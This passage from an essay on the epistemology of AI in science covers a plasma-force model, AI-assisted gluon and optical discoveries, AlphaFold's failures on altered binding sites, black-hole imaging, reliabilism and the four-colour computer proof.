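Here fᵢⱼ is the push or pull of sphere *j* on sphere *i*, divided by the mass of sphere *i*. The next term covers forces from the surroundings, and the last term is drag from the gas, which grows with the sphere's velocity vᵢ. A separate small neural network learned each of these terms.

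The researchers also restricted what each network could take into account. The network for forces between spheres received only the horizontal distance between the two spheres, their heights, and their average heights, which stood in for size because heavier spheres float lower. It didn't receive their horizontal positions, so it couldn't learn that two spheres repel each other more strongly on the left side of the chamber than on the right. The researchers didn't impose the familiar restriction that fᵢⱼ and fⱼᵢ obey Newton's third law, so the model could learn unequal forces.

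In all five experiments the model predicted the accelerations in held-back parts of the recordings with an R² above 0.99. The network that predicted orbits without Newton's law had scored even higher, so this alone shows little about the forces. As Yu and colleagues point out, the three terms could each be wrong and still add up to the right total. They therefore made further checks:

- They worked out each sphere's mass from its drag, and again from the forces between spheres. The two results agreed closely.
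- Theory implies that two spheres at the same height should push on each other equally. The model predicted this although nobody had built it in.
- They simulated particles that followed the textbook rules for charge, and the model recovered those rules. It therefore doesn't seem to produce departures from the textbook by itself.

For one pair of spheres at different heights, the model showed that the upper one was pushed about twice as hard as the lower one when they were close together. When they were further apart vertically, the upper sphere attracted the lower one. Theorists had already predicted such one-way forces, and the model confirmed and measured them.

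It also contradicted two common assumptions. The first is that λ, the distance over which the plasma hides a sphere's charge from other spheres, depends only on the plasma. The researchers found that λ varied almost threefold and was longer for larger spheres. They think the wakes are responsible. An earlier experiment had also found that λ increased with sphere size.

The other assumption is that a sphere's charge is proportional to its diameter, and so to the cube root of its mass. A sphere with eight times the mass should then have twice the charge. Yu and colleagues found that charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, with higher powers at higher gas pressures. At 0.80, eight times the mass means about 5.3 times the charge. The researchers don't know why the power can exceed a third. Collisions between ions and gas atoms are an obvious possible cause, but they should make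 the power smaller than a third.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) criticises AI in physics for moving towards black boxes, often sacrificing simpler solutions and deeper understanding. The plasma model shows that this isn't inevitable. Its three networks have only about 3,300 weights in total, compared with 109 million in the orbit network, and the model runs on an ordinary PC, according to GeekWeek's *AI zmienia fizykę. Odkryła nieznane wcześniej siły w plazmowym pyle*. Nobody had to interpret the weights, because each network's output was a quantity that physicists already understood. But the physicists had to know a good deal about the forces before they started.

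### Two results from 2026

AI systems have often rediscovered things that physicists already knew. For instance, WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) describes a system that found known patterns among particles in data from the 1950s and 1960s. Such results are weaker evidence than they seem. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) argue in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* that people who build a program to find a known law may unintentionally steer the program towards it. Two papers from 2026, however, claim new discoveries.

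The first is about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate how likely a collision is to have a particular result from a quantity called an amplitude. Each gluon can spin in one of two directions relative to its motion, labeled plus and minus. According to a standard argument, in the simplest approximation the amplitude is zero if there are more than three gluons and all but one are plus. But the argument depends on choosing a convenient reference direction, and this choice breaks down when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

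Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, showed that the amplitude needn't be zero in that case. For four gluons, its central part is

½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄),

where each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons. The result can only be 1, 0 or −1. The formulas soon become much longer, and the one for six gluons has 32 terms. For one class of collisions, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a simple formula for any number of gluons, and another OpenAI model proved it. The physicists checked it by hand with a standard method of calculation. They also confirmed that it has properties any such amplitude must have, including the right behaviour when one gluon's energy shrinks to zero.

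Some of the authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in this claim, but outsiders can check a formula more easily than most claims about AI. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), which explains why these amplitudes normally vanish, mentions the new results as an exception. The result is mathematical, however, and no collider could observe it, because the special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a space-time with two dimensions of time.

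The second result, reported in *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comes from language-model agents connected to an optical bench. The agents could shape a laser beam with more than two million pixels, send it through a diffuser that scrambled it, and record the result with a camera. The researchers told them only to explore how optical computing could serve AI. Over about 21 hours, the agents considered several ideas, wrote 163 research notes and ran experiments. They settled on what the paper calls optical bilinear interaction.

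The idea is easiest to see with two overlapping light waves of strengths *a* and *b*. A camera measures the square of their combined strength. If the waves are in step, that is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

The last term multiplies the two inputs. Language models perform huge numbers of such multiplications when they compare the tokens in a passage with one another, and doing some of them with light might be faster and use less energy.

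Yang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is the first time an AI system has found and tested a previously unreported physical mechanism by itself. That claim is open to doubt, because the term 2ab is ordinary interference, which physicists have understood for two centuries. If anything is new, it is probably the use the agents found for interference. The agents do seem to have done most of the research themselves, which no program in the other cases did.

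### Could the machine have taught the physicists?

In their 2022 paper, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues asked how anyone could tell whether an AI system had gained scientific understanding. They started from Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's idea that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can see without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands how heat affects the speed of electronic components can tell, without simulating every transistor, that Thompson's circuit may malfunction in a hot room.

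On this view, a machine understands the theory if it sees such consequences and uses them in a new situation, or if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. Krenn and colleagues turned the second condition into a test. A teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, in various contexts. If the referee finds their explanations equally good, and the explanations aren't trivial, the teacher has scientific understanding.

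Thompson's program clearly fails, because it produced a string of bits and couldn't answer any questions about it. Thompson couldn't have passed as the teacher either, since he didn't know how the circuit told the tones apart.

Urania fails too, because it returned layouts and predicted sensitivities but no explanations. The physicists who explained three of its designs could probably pass. Krenn and colleagues would call the program a source of inspiration, because it produced a surprising solution and people supplied the understanding. They would describe the plasma model as more like a microscope, which shows people something they couldn't otherwise measure. The model could predict forces but couldn't explain why charge depends so strongly on mass. Yu and colleagues couldn't explain that either, but they could explain the one-way forces.

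The language models of 2026 come closer, because they can at least take the test. A model that has proved a formula can answer questions about it, and one that has written 163 notes about an experiment can discuss its results. But neither paper reports such a test. The human authors can explain the gluon formula, but that doesn't show how well the models could teach it. A referee would have to ask for more than definitions, since earlier models could define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to use it. It would be better to ask what happens to the amplitude if one gluon changes from plus to minus, or what the camera would record if the two light waves were out of step.

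If teacher and student gave equally poor explanations, the referee couldn't tell them apart, so the result depends on how strictly the referee judges what is trivial. Krenn and colleagues also leave aside whether the explanation is true. A naval surgeon in the 1860s could have taught a student the mistaken theory that acids prevent scurvy, and both might have answered a referee's questions equally well. This is defensible, because people learn a great deal from Newton's theory of gravity, which isn't exactly true either. But a physicist who wants to rely on a new effect needs to know that the explanation is right, and the test doesn't show that.

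Failing to meet Krenn and colleagues' conditions isn't conclusive either. They offer the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and a machine might understand something it couldn't put into words. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) questions whether a machine has to understand anything to give people new understanding. The detectors suggest it doesn't, because the program that gave Adhikari's team a new way to amplify a signal was only adjusting numbers to raise a score.

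### What the explanations added

Thompson's circuit worked before anyone could explain it, and the simulator had predicted the detectors' performance before anyone knew why they were so sensitive. The explanations were still useful, most clearly for finding where a design would fail. After simplifying the three detectors, the physicists calculated the noise that heat would cause in the mirror coatings. It was unacceptably high in the designs that relied on very short cavities between lightweight mirrors. They knew that the laser makes a small spot on each mirror in a short cavity, and that a small spot averages out less of the coating's random movement, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the optimisation again. The all-purpose design still needs better coatings before it can deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

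A simulator that included heat from the start might have avoided the problem without anyone explaining the design. But somebody has to decide what a simulator should include, and understanding the design helped the physicists see which cavities to worry about. Thompson had to look for his circuit's limits mainly by trying things, and he could try only a few.

Explanations also made it possible to use the ideas elsewhere. Because Thompson couldn't identify the part of his circuit that measured time, he couldn't reuse it in another circuit. Even moving the whole circuit across the chip required a further search to get a perfect result. The detector physicists knew what the two laser beams in a design were for, so they could change it without starting again. Two separate lasers are hard to keep exactly in step, so they worked out how to feed both arms from one laser, using extra mirrors. In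 the gluon case, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. A formula for five gravitons that has 44 terms when written out in full simplifies, in a special case, to a product of three simple factors.

Yu and colleagues can report how charge depended on mass in five plasma experiments with argon. Because they can't explain this dependence, they can't predict what it would be in another gas or at much higher pressure without measuring it.

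People also need some understanding to recognise when a high score is meaningless. Urania measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies in each range, because with fewer it often produced designs that were extremely sensitive only at the frequencies it tested. In Thompson's experiment, circuits that merely copied their input at first scored better than they should have, because his measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on these useless circuits until he corrected the scoring. To catch such problems, the researchers had to understand what they were measuring and be suspicious of easy success, but they didn't need to understand how the winning designs worked.

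The agents on the optical bench did some of this checking themselves. In an earlier experiment, they had focused light through a scattering material. One agent, assigned to criticise the others' claims, decided that the data didn't support the stronger claim that the system could also reconstruct images. A further experiment gave a negative result, and the agents limited their conclusion. This is encouraging, but people still have to check the critic's work, and checking can take much longer than the research. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a case in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a physics topic and drafted a paper on it within hours. People then spent weeks checking the calculations.

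Physicists may therefore be tempted to skip the explanation. Logan Wright, a physicist at Yale who lets Claude control laser experiments, expects an AI system will soon design an experiment that people can't comprehend, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* Whether the results would count as science is still debated.

Suppose somebody built one of the detectors that nobody has explained. Physicists could measure its sensitivity without knowing why it was so high, by moving a mirror a known tiny distance and seeing whether the output changed as it should. They would have more trouble with a strange signal that might come from an exploding star. Nobody has recorded gravitational waves from such an explosion, so they would have no confirmed example to compare it with, just as the teams that made the first images of black holes had no correct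 picture to compare theirs with. Physicists would have to rule out that the detector had produced the signal itself, which is hard if they don't know what can go wrong inside it. A second detector with a different design would help, since two unlike instruments are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

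## Protein structures, black-hole images and trust in a method's record

Biologists can check the results of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, more easily than physicists could check those of an unexplained detector. Nobody can fully explain how AlphaFold arrives at a shape, but laboratories can determine many of the same shapes by experiment, so people can count how often its predictions are right.

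A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but working out the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It also looks up related proteins in other species, because if two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts where other molecules, such as drugs, attach to a protein.

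### Blind tests and a confidence score

Because a program may do well on proteins it has already seen, a competition called CASP gives entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the chain was about 1 ångström, which is a ten-billionth of a metre and less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

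*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* attributes AlphaFold's wide adoption to CASP and to the many laboratory studies that followed. Some of those studies tested whether predicted protein shapes are good enough for finding drugs. Researchers searched for new molecules that attach to a protein, using both predicted shapes and shapes determined in the laboratory. They found about as many molecules with the predicted shapes, and the molecules were about equally good. Earlier comparisons with known structures had suggested that the predicted shapes were worse, because small molecules were placed less accurately in them.

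AlphaFold 3 also did well on a standard set of proteins with small molecules attached. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) report that it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 81 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method. When the programs were given the part of the protein where the molecule attaches, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 per cent and a traditional program that estimates physical forces reached about 60 per cent.

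AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The developers trained the program to predict how well the distances between nearby atoms in its predicted shape would match those in the real one, and the score is that prediction. Above 70, the chain is usually in the right place, though the side groups that stick out from it may not be. Above 90, the prediction is very likely to agree closely with an experiment. A biologist can therefore rely on the high-scoring parts of a predicted protein and ignore the low-scoring ones.

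The scores are less useful for choosing between similar predictions. AlphaFold usually produces five candidate shapes and ranks them by an overall confidence score. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) compared the candidates for 100 proteins with laboratory structures. AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate candidate first only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. On a scale of similarity from 0 to 1, its top-ranked candidate was on average only about 0.01 worse than the best one, though the largest gap was 0.17.

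Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 tended to be more confident when its training data contained a protein of similar shape. That makes some sense, since a familiar shape is more likely to be right. But a biologist who has altered a protein wants to know whether it still has that shape, and a confidence score that partly measures familiarity could mislead her.

### Wrecking the binding site

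Masters and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models place a molecule in a protein according to the forces that hold it there. They began with CDK2, a human protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help hold it. In three separate tests, the researchers replaced all eleven amino acids that touch ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side group, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily, and finally each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

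They also ran physical simulations of the altered proteins to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in the pocket. The table compares these estimates with the models' predictions.

| Change to the pocket | Chance that ATP stays, by simulation | Where the four models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket, at or near its true position |
| All eleven to glycine | 42% | In the pocket, in much the same position |
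| All eleven to phenylalanine | 0% | Entirely in the pocket in two models, and still drawn towards it in the other two |
| Each to a dissimilar amino acid | 0% | In the pocket, in much the same position |

The second row is weak evidence against the models, because the simulations suggest that ATP would often stay in a pocket lined with glycine. The last two rows are much stronger evidence. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

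The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so they might have reproduced a memorized structure. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a drug-like molecule attached to MEK1, a protein that none of the models had trained on. Three of the four models placed the molecule correctly in the natural protein and kept it in almost exactly the same place after every change.

The researchers then made the same three kinds of change to 285 proteins and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For each kind of change, AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly in the same position. The confidence score was little help in spotting these errors. Among predictions scoring above 80, the molecule was within 2 ångströms of its natural position in 78 per cent of those for unaltered proteins and 42 to 52 per cent of those for altered ones.

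Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the test relies on simulations and on what chemists know about charge and size. The models also have to place the molecule somewhere, even if it wouldn't attach at all. But they could have placed it elsewhere on the protein, or given the placement a low confidence score.

The models did respond to some changes. Two placed ATP's flat ring in a favourable position against a flat amino acid that the researchers had introduced. In another test, the researchers attached small methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which should weaken its binding to a protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues counted this as the expected response, but in their own simulations the glucose still had an 81 per cent chance of staying in the pocket at that stage. The chance fell to 6 per cent only after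 the second methyl group. So Chai-1 may have responded to the change without predicting its effect correctly.

Masters and colleagues think the models' inputs are partly responsible. After eleven changes, the search for related proteins probably still finds the same ones, so most of the model's input is unchanged. Feldman and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in whole proteins. They replaced up to 40 per cent of the amino acids with ones chosen to disrupt the structure, and AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. Another program, ESMFold, which doesn't look up related proteins, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements, but it is less accurate on natural proteins.

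A program can be very accurate on natural proteins without calculating any forces, because evolution has removed most of the chains that don't work. If all of a protein's relatives have a pocket for ATP, it almost certainly has one too. Similarly, the network that predicted orbits could extend an ellipse without using Newton's law, because every planet in its data moved in an ellipse.

This is enough for a biologist who wants the shape of a newly discovered natural protein, but not for a chemist who wants to know whether a drug will still attach to a tumour protein after a mutation. Most single mutations leave the overall fold intact, so a program that always predicted "no change" would usually be right about the fold but would not help the chemist. Masters and colleagues recommend checking such predictions with physical simulations or experiments.

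### Filling in the picture of a black hole

Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in a laboratory, but astronomers have no better picture of a black hole to compare theirs with. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to achieve the resolution of a single dish the size of the Earth. Each pair of telescopes samples only a little of the information in the picture, and very different pictures can fit the same samples. Imaging programs select among them by adding assumptions, such as that brightness is never negative and changes smoothly.

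The team published the first image, of the black hole in the galaxy M87, in 2019. It had run several imaging programs, none of them a neural network, with many different settings. The resulting images showed a ring but differed in where its bright spots were, so the team didn't trust the spots. The work is slow. An image from 2018 observations appeared only in 2024, and the planned expansion of the telescope will produce far more data.

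Doboszewski and Elder examine machine-learning methods that could speed up this work. One of them, R2D2, was built for another radio telescope but might be adapted. It improves an image in stages, with a separate neural network at each stage:

new image = old image + network(old image, residual).

The residual is the part of the measurements that the old image doesn't account for. Astronomers can see fine detail appear in the image after each stage, but they can't explain why a network's correction added a particular detail.

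Another method, PRIMO, used the observations behind the 2019 image of M87's black hole to make one about twice as sharp. PRIMO, which isn't a neural network, learned from 30,720 simulated images how coarse and fine features tend to go together, and it uses those patterns to fill in what the telescopes missed. Its weakness is that it depends on the simulations. Astronomers have tested simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy against eleven observations, and none has matched them all. They can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculation is too coarse. Doboszewski and Elder find this opacity more worrying than the neural networks' opacity, because nobody knows what to correct.

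They argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method without explaining it if it passes certain checks:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, including ones that nobody expects to see.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices may introduce.
3. The method has first proved itself on objects or conditions that astronomers have already studied by other means.
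4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

If a method passes the first three checks, they would let astronomers use it to monitor black holes already imaged, but they would also require the fourth check for anything new, such as finer detail than the telescopes could previously see.

A case from cosmology shows why the first check matters. Researchers trained a network on simulated galaxies to estimate, from the properties of a single galaxy, how much matter the universe contains, and it came within about 10 per cent. But networks trained on either of two sets of simulations failed on galaxies from the other. Because the networks were opaque, it was hard to tell what they had learned that didn't carry over.

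In a more successful case, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope, and researchers trained a network on them. The network then found 2,487 possible new trails, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68 per cent. The final list is still trustworthy, because people who can recognise a trail checked the candidates.

The fourth check is more reliable the more independent the methods are. Suppose each of two imaging programs has a 10 per cent chance of producing the same false bright spot. If their errors are unrelated, both will show the spot only 1 per cent of the time, so agreement is strong evidence. If both get the spot from a shared assumption, both will show it 10 per cent of the time. PRIMO's simulations used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same data, so its agreement with the 2019 image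 is weaker evidence than it seems. No independent evidence yet confirms the extra sharpness of PRIMO's image, and Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on it. PRIMO's creators also published a version blurred to the telescope's actual resolution.

### Computational reliabilism

These checks are an application of *computational reliabilism*, a theory that the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. They wanted to explain how scientists can be justified in believing the results of a simulation that is essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense that no person could follow all its relevant steps. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

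1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that gives true results most of the time. Philosophers had already used this idea to explain why people can trust their eyesight without knowing how it works.
2. A computer program can be such a process.
3. People can find out whether a program is reliable without following each step. They can test whether it solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, see whether its results hold up under different assumptions, look at the record of similar programs, and ask experts to judge its design and results.
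4. So people can be justified in believing an opaque program's results.

In 2021 Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI. A randomised trial gives the same kind of evidence about a medicine. For AlphaFold, CASP compared the program's predictions with measurements, and the years of laboratory use since then provide a record. A reliabilist should also welcome the test by Masters and colleagues, because it shows where the program stops being reliable.

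Shen (2022) goes further in *Trust in AI*, arguing that being able to run a system at will and watch what it does is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while understanding its internal workings is neither. He points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. But he accepts that looking inside a system can reduce the number of tests people need, and can help when they can't say in advance exactly what they want it to do.

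In *AI's black box problem* (Malone), the physicist David Sutherland also puts testing first, calling reproducibility more important than interpretability. But reproducibility alone is not enough. Anyone can rerun a model on CDK2's disrupted binding pocket and find ATP in the same impossible place. To learn whether a result is true, other researchers have to reproduce it by a different method or check it against a measurement.

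### What 3,000 successes prove

If a hospital tested a language model on 3,000 past patients and found no mistakes, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the model's error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed once in a thousand cases would have only about a 4.97 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 independent cases without a failure. The same calculation works for any method with a perfect record.

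Even after passing all 3,000 tests, the method could still fail nearly 1,000 times in a million cases. A single failure in those tests would raise that limit to about 1,600 in a million.

The calculation is also valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose the 3,000 proteins in a test belonged to 100 families, each with 30 members so alike that a program would get all of them right or all of them wrong. The test would then contain only 100 independent cases, and the limit on the failure rate would be about 3 in 100.

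The limit also applies only if future cases are like those tested. If 1 per cent were of a new kind on which the method always failed, the overall failure rate could be about 11 in 1,000, eleven times the limit that the clean record seemed to guarantee. More tests of the old kind would hardly lower that figure. Proteins with wrecked binding sites are a new kind of case for AlphaFold 3, and its results on natural proteins did not indicate how it would perform on them.

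### Objections to relying on a record

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object that nobody has a clear way to tell when an opaque system has been through enough tests, or varied enough ones. The calculation above covers only the number of tests. To vary them enough, researchers have to think of how future cases might differ, and they can overlook something, as a team testing the film-review model might have overlooked the actors' names. Schuster and Boge conclude that people should still want to know what a system responds to.

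A reliabilist can reply that ideas for tests don't have to come from looking inside the system. Masters and colleagues thought of wrecking the binding site because they knew what holds ATP in place, and they didn't need to know what happens inside AlphaFold. This is a good defence of testing, but a reliabilist who makes it must accept that a method's record can't show on its own that the method is reliable.

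Reliabilism also faces a long-standing objection that philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind any result can be described in many ways, and its reliability depends on the description. "AlphaFold 3 placing a molecule on a protein", "AlphaFold 3 placing a molecule on a natural protein" and "AlphaFold 3 placing a molecule on a protein with eleven altered amino acids" may all describe the same prediction, or nearly the same one, but they have very different success rates. Doboszewski and Elder's third check partly addresses this problem by tying trust to conditions already explored, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide which differences between cases matter.

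Other critics think a reliable process isn't enough if the believer has no reason to think it is reliable. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant who is always right about where the president is, but has no evidence that he has this power. It seems irrational for him to believe his hunches. Durán and Formanek have a good answer, because scientists who have checked a program's record do have evidence that it is reliable. A user who has never heard of that record is closer to the clairvoyant, unless she has good reason to rely on people who know it.

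### What links the model to the world

Reliabilism explains when people may believe a model's prediction, but not when the model helps them understand what it predicts. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that opacity is seldom the main obstacle to understanding. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, retell her example of a program that calculates factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The program might multiply the numbers in a loop, or it might work out 5 × (the factorial of 4), then 4 × (the factorial of 3), and so on. A scientist who needs the factorial of 5 doesn't need to know which method her program uses.

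According to Sullivan, the limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. She compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have a great deal of evidence connecting the look of a mole with cancer, so the network can add to what they understand. The other was meant to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its makers suggested that hormones before birth shape both facial features and sexual orientation, but the network might have been responding to hairstyles or poses. Without evidence for the proposed link, the network's success would explain very little even if every step it took were easy to follow.

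Her argument works well against the idea that complexity by itself prevents understanding, but it is less convincing as a reason to ignore what happens inside a model. Researchers looking for evidence about a link need to know which features the model uses, and opacity can keep them from finding out. In the face example, looking inside the network might show whether it was using the jaw or the hairstyle.

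AlphaFold also has more than one link to the world. Laboratory work strongly supports the link between its predictions and the shapes of natural proteins. It hasn't shown that AlphaFold places a molecule because of the forces in the binding pocket, and the tests with wrecked binding sites are evidence that it often doesn't. AlphaFold also doesn't show the steps by which a chain folds. Kaiser and colleagues note that the chemist Alan Fersht called that a different type of challenge from predicting the finished structure.

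### Explaining a model and explaining nature

Researchers often try to learn about nature by training a network and then using another program to explain its predictions. For an X-ray, the explanation may be a map that highlights the parts of the picture that most affected the diagnosis. The explanation can misdescribe the network, and Schuster and Boge point out that there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with. They recommend checking that a method gives consistent explanations in similar cases and that different methods agree. Because several methods can agree and all be wrong, they want each method tested separately first.

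A simpler model that copies a system's outputs may reach them differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, was biased against black people. Doboszewski and Elder report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticised ProPublica's explanation because it reproduced the program's results but couldn't show how COMPAS reached them.

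Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly accurate explanation of a perfectly reliable model isn't yet an explanation of nature. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happens, and tests of an explanation compare the explanation with the model. Neither shows whether the model gets its answers in the way that nature produces the outcome.

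They develop the argument with chest X-rays. Some networks that detected Covid-19 relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the picture, because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The explanations correctly showed that the networks used the markers. But people already had to know that a marker was irrelevant to the disease and a cloudy patch in the lung was relevant, because the explanations did not show this. In this case testing also exposed the problem, since the networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

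Oh and Jin then imagine a misleading feature that accompanies the disease in every hospital. For example, sick patients might always lie differently on the table. A network that used posture and one that used the lungs would give the same answers everywhere, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by ordinary testing. They would have to create an unusual case, such as a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. An explanation could help by revealing that a network used posture, but somebody would still have to know that posture doesn't cause the disease.

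Finally, they imagine two models that agree with nature in every possible case but work differently inside. Explanations of the two models would differ, and at most one could describe how nature works. This resembles the factorial example, except that here the scientist wants to know which method nature uses.

The last step is sound for mechanisms but too strong for some other kinds of explanation. If a future AlphaFold were right about every possible chain, it would correctly predict how changing any amino acid would affect the structure. Its users still wouldn't learn from it how a chain folds, but on a causal account they would already understand a good deal, even if the program's internal steps looked nothing like a folding protein.

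Oh and Jin accept the reliabilist's view for predictions and object only when people use it to support claims about how nature works. They consider whether researchers could justify such claims by building known causes into a model from the start, as the physicists in the plasma study did with the forces on their particles. They say this can work, but that the knowledge of the causes then comes from the researchers, and the model can reveal nature's structure only as far as those assumptions are right.

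They still think explanations of models can suggest hypotheses. If an explanation showed that AlphaFold 3 placed a drug where it did largely because of one amino acid in the pocket, a chemist could replace that amino acid in the real protein and measure whether the drug still attached. If the drug no longer attached, and the rest of the protein had kept its shape, she would have evidence that the amino acid helps hold the drug.

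## Computer proofs that no one has read through

Mathematicians who doubt a proof can sometimes have a computer check every step against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, they can accept it without understanding it or relying on the track record of whoever produced it. AlphaFold's predictions can't be checked this way, so a chemist who doubts one has to test it on a real protein.

### Four colours

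In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and wondered whether four colours were enough for any map. Regions that share a border must have different colours, each region must be in one piece, and touching at a single point doesn't count as sharing a border. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

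Like Kempe, they supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few regions as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer regions.

1. This smallest map can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that region with one neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours and then put the region back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions *reducible* if an argument of this kind rules it out.
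2. Some region must have five neighbours or fewer. If three regions meet at every corner and n is the number of a region's neighbours, then Σ(6 − n) = 12, so n can't be 6 or more everywhere. Kempe correctly ruled out regions with up to four neighbours, but his argument for five was wrong.
3. Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. They showed, mostly by hand, that the smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that every arrangement on the list is reducible, so no such map exists.

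The largest of these arrangements sit inside a ring of 14 other regions. There are 199,291 essentially different ways to colour such a ring, and the program had to deal with all of them.

Few people read even the part Appel and Haken did by hand. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 per cent of it for a thesis in 1981 and found a serious error, which Appel and Haken corrected in a book in 1989. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas later tried to read the proof, gave up, and found it easier to write their own. Their proof uses only 633 arrangements but still requires a computer.

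### Tymoczko's objection

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the four-color theorem has changed what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, which means a mathematician can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody can do that with the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Mathematicians know only that a machine ran a certain program and printed the result, and that such machines are usually right. Physicists have the same kind of evidence from their experiments, so Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

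Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, but some of his proofs are too long to write down, so he only reports that he has checked them. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, even though we have better reasons to believe the computer.

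Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs often contain long calculations, and that a reader who accepts such a proof already relies on the person or machine that did the calculations. Mathematicians also rely on one another. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and hardly anyone has read them all. If Tymoczko is right, much of mathematics was already partly empirical before mathematicians used computers in proofs.

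I think this reply shows that computers are less special than Tymoczko believed, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about the evidence.

 

Schmidt's discovery is also evidence against treating the computer as the weak point, because he found the error in the part that people had checked.

### How a proof assistant works

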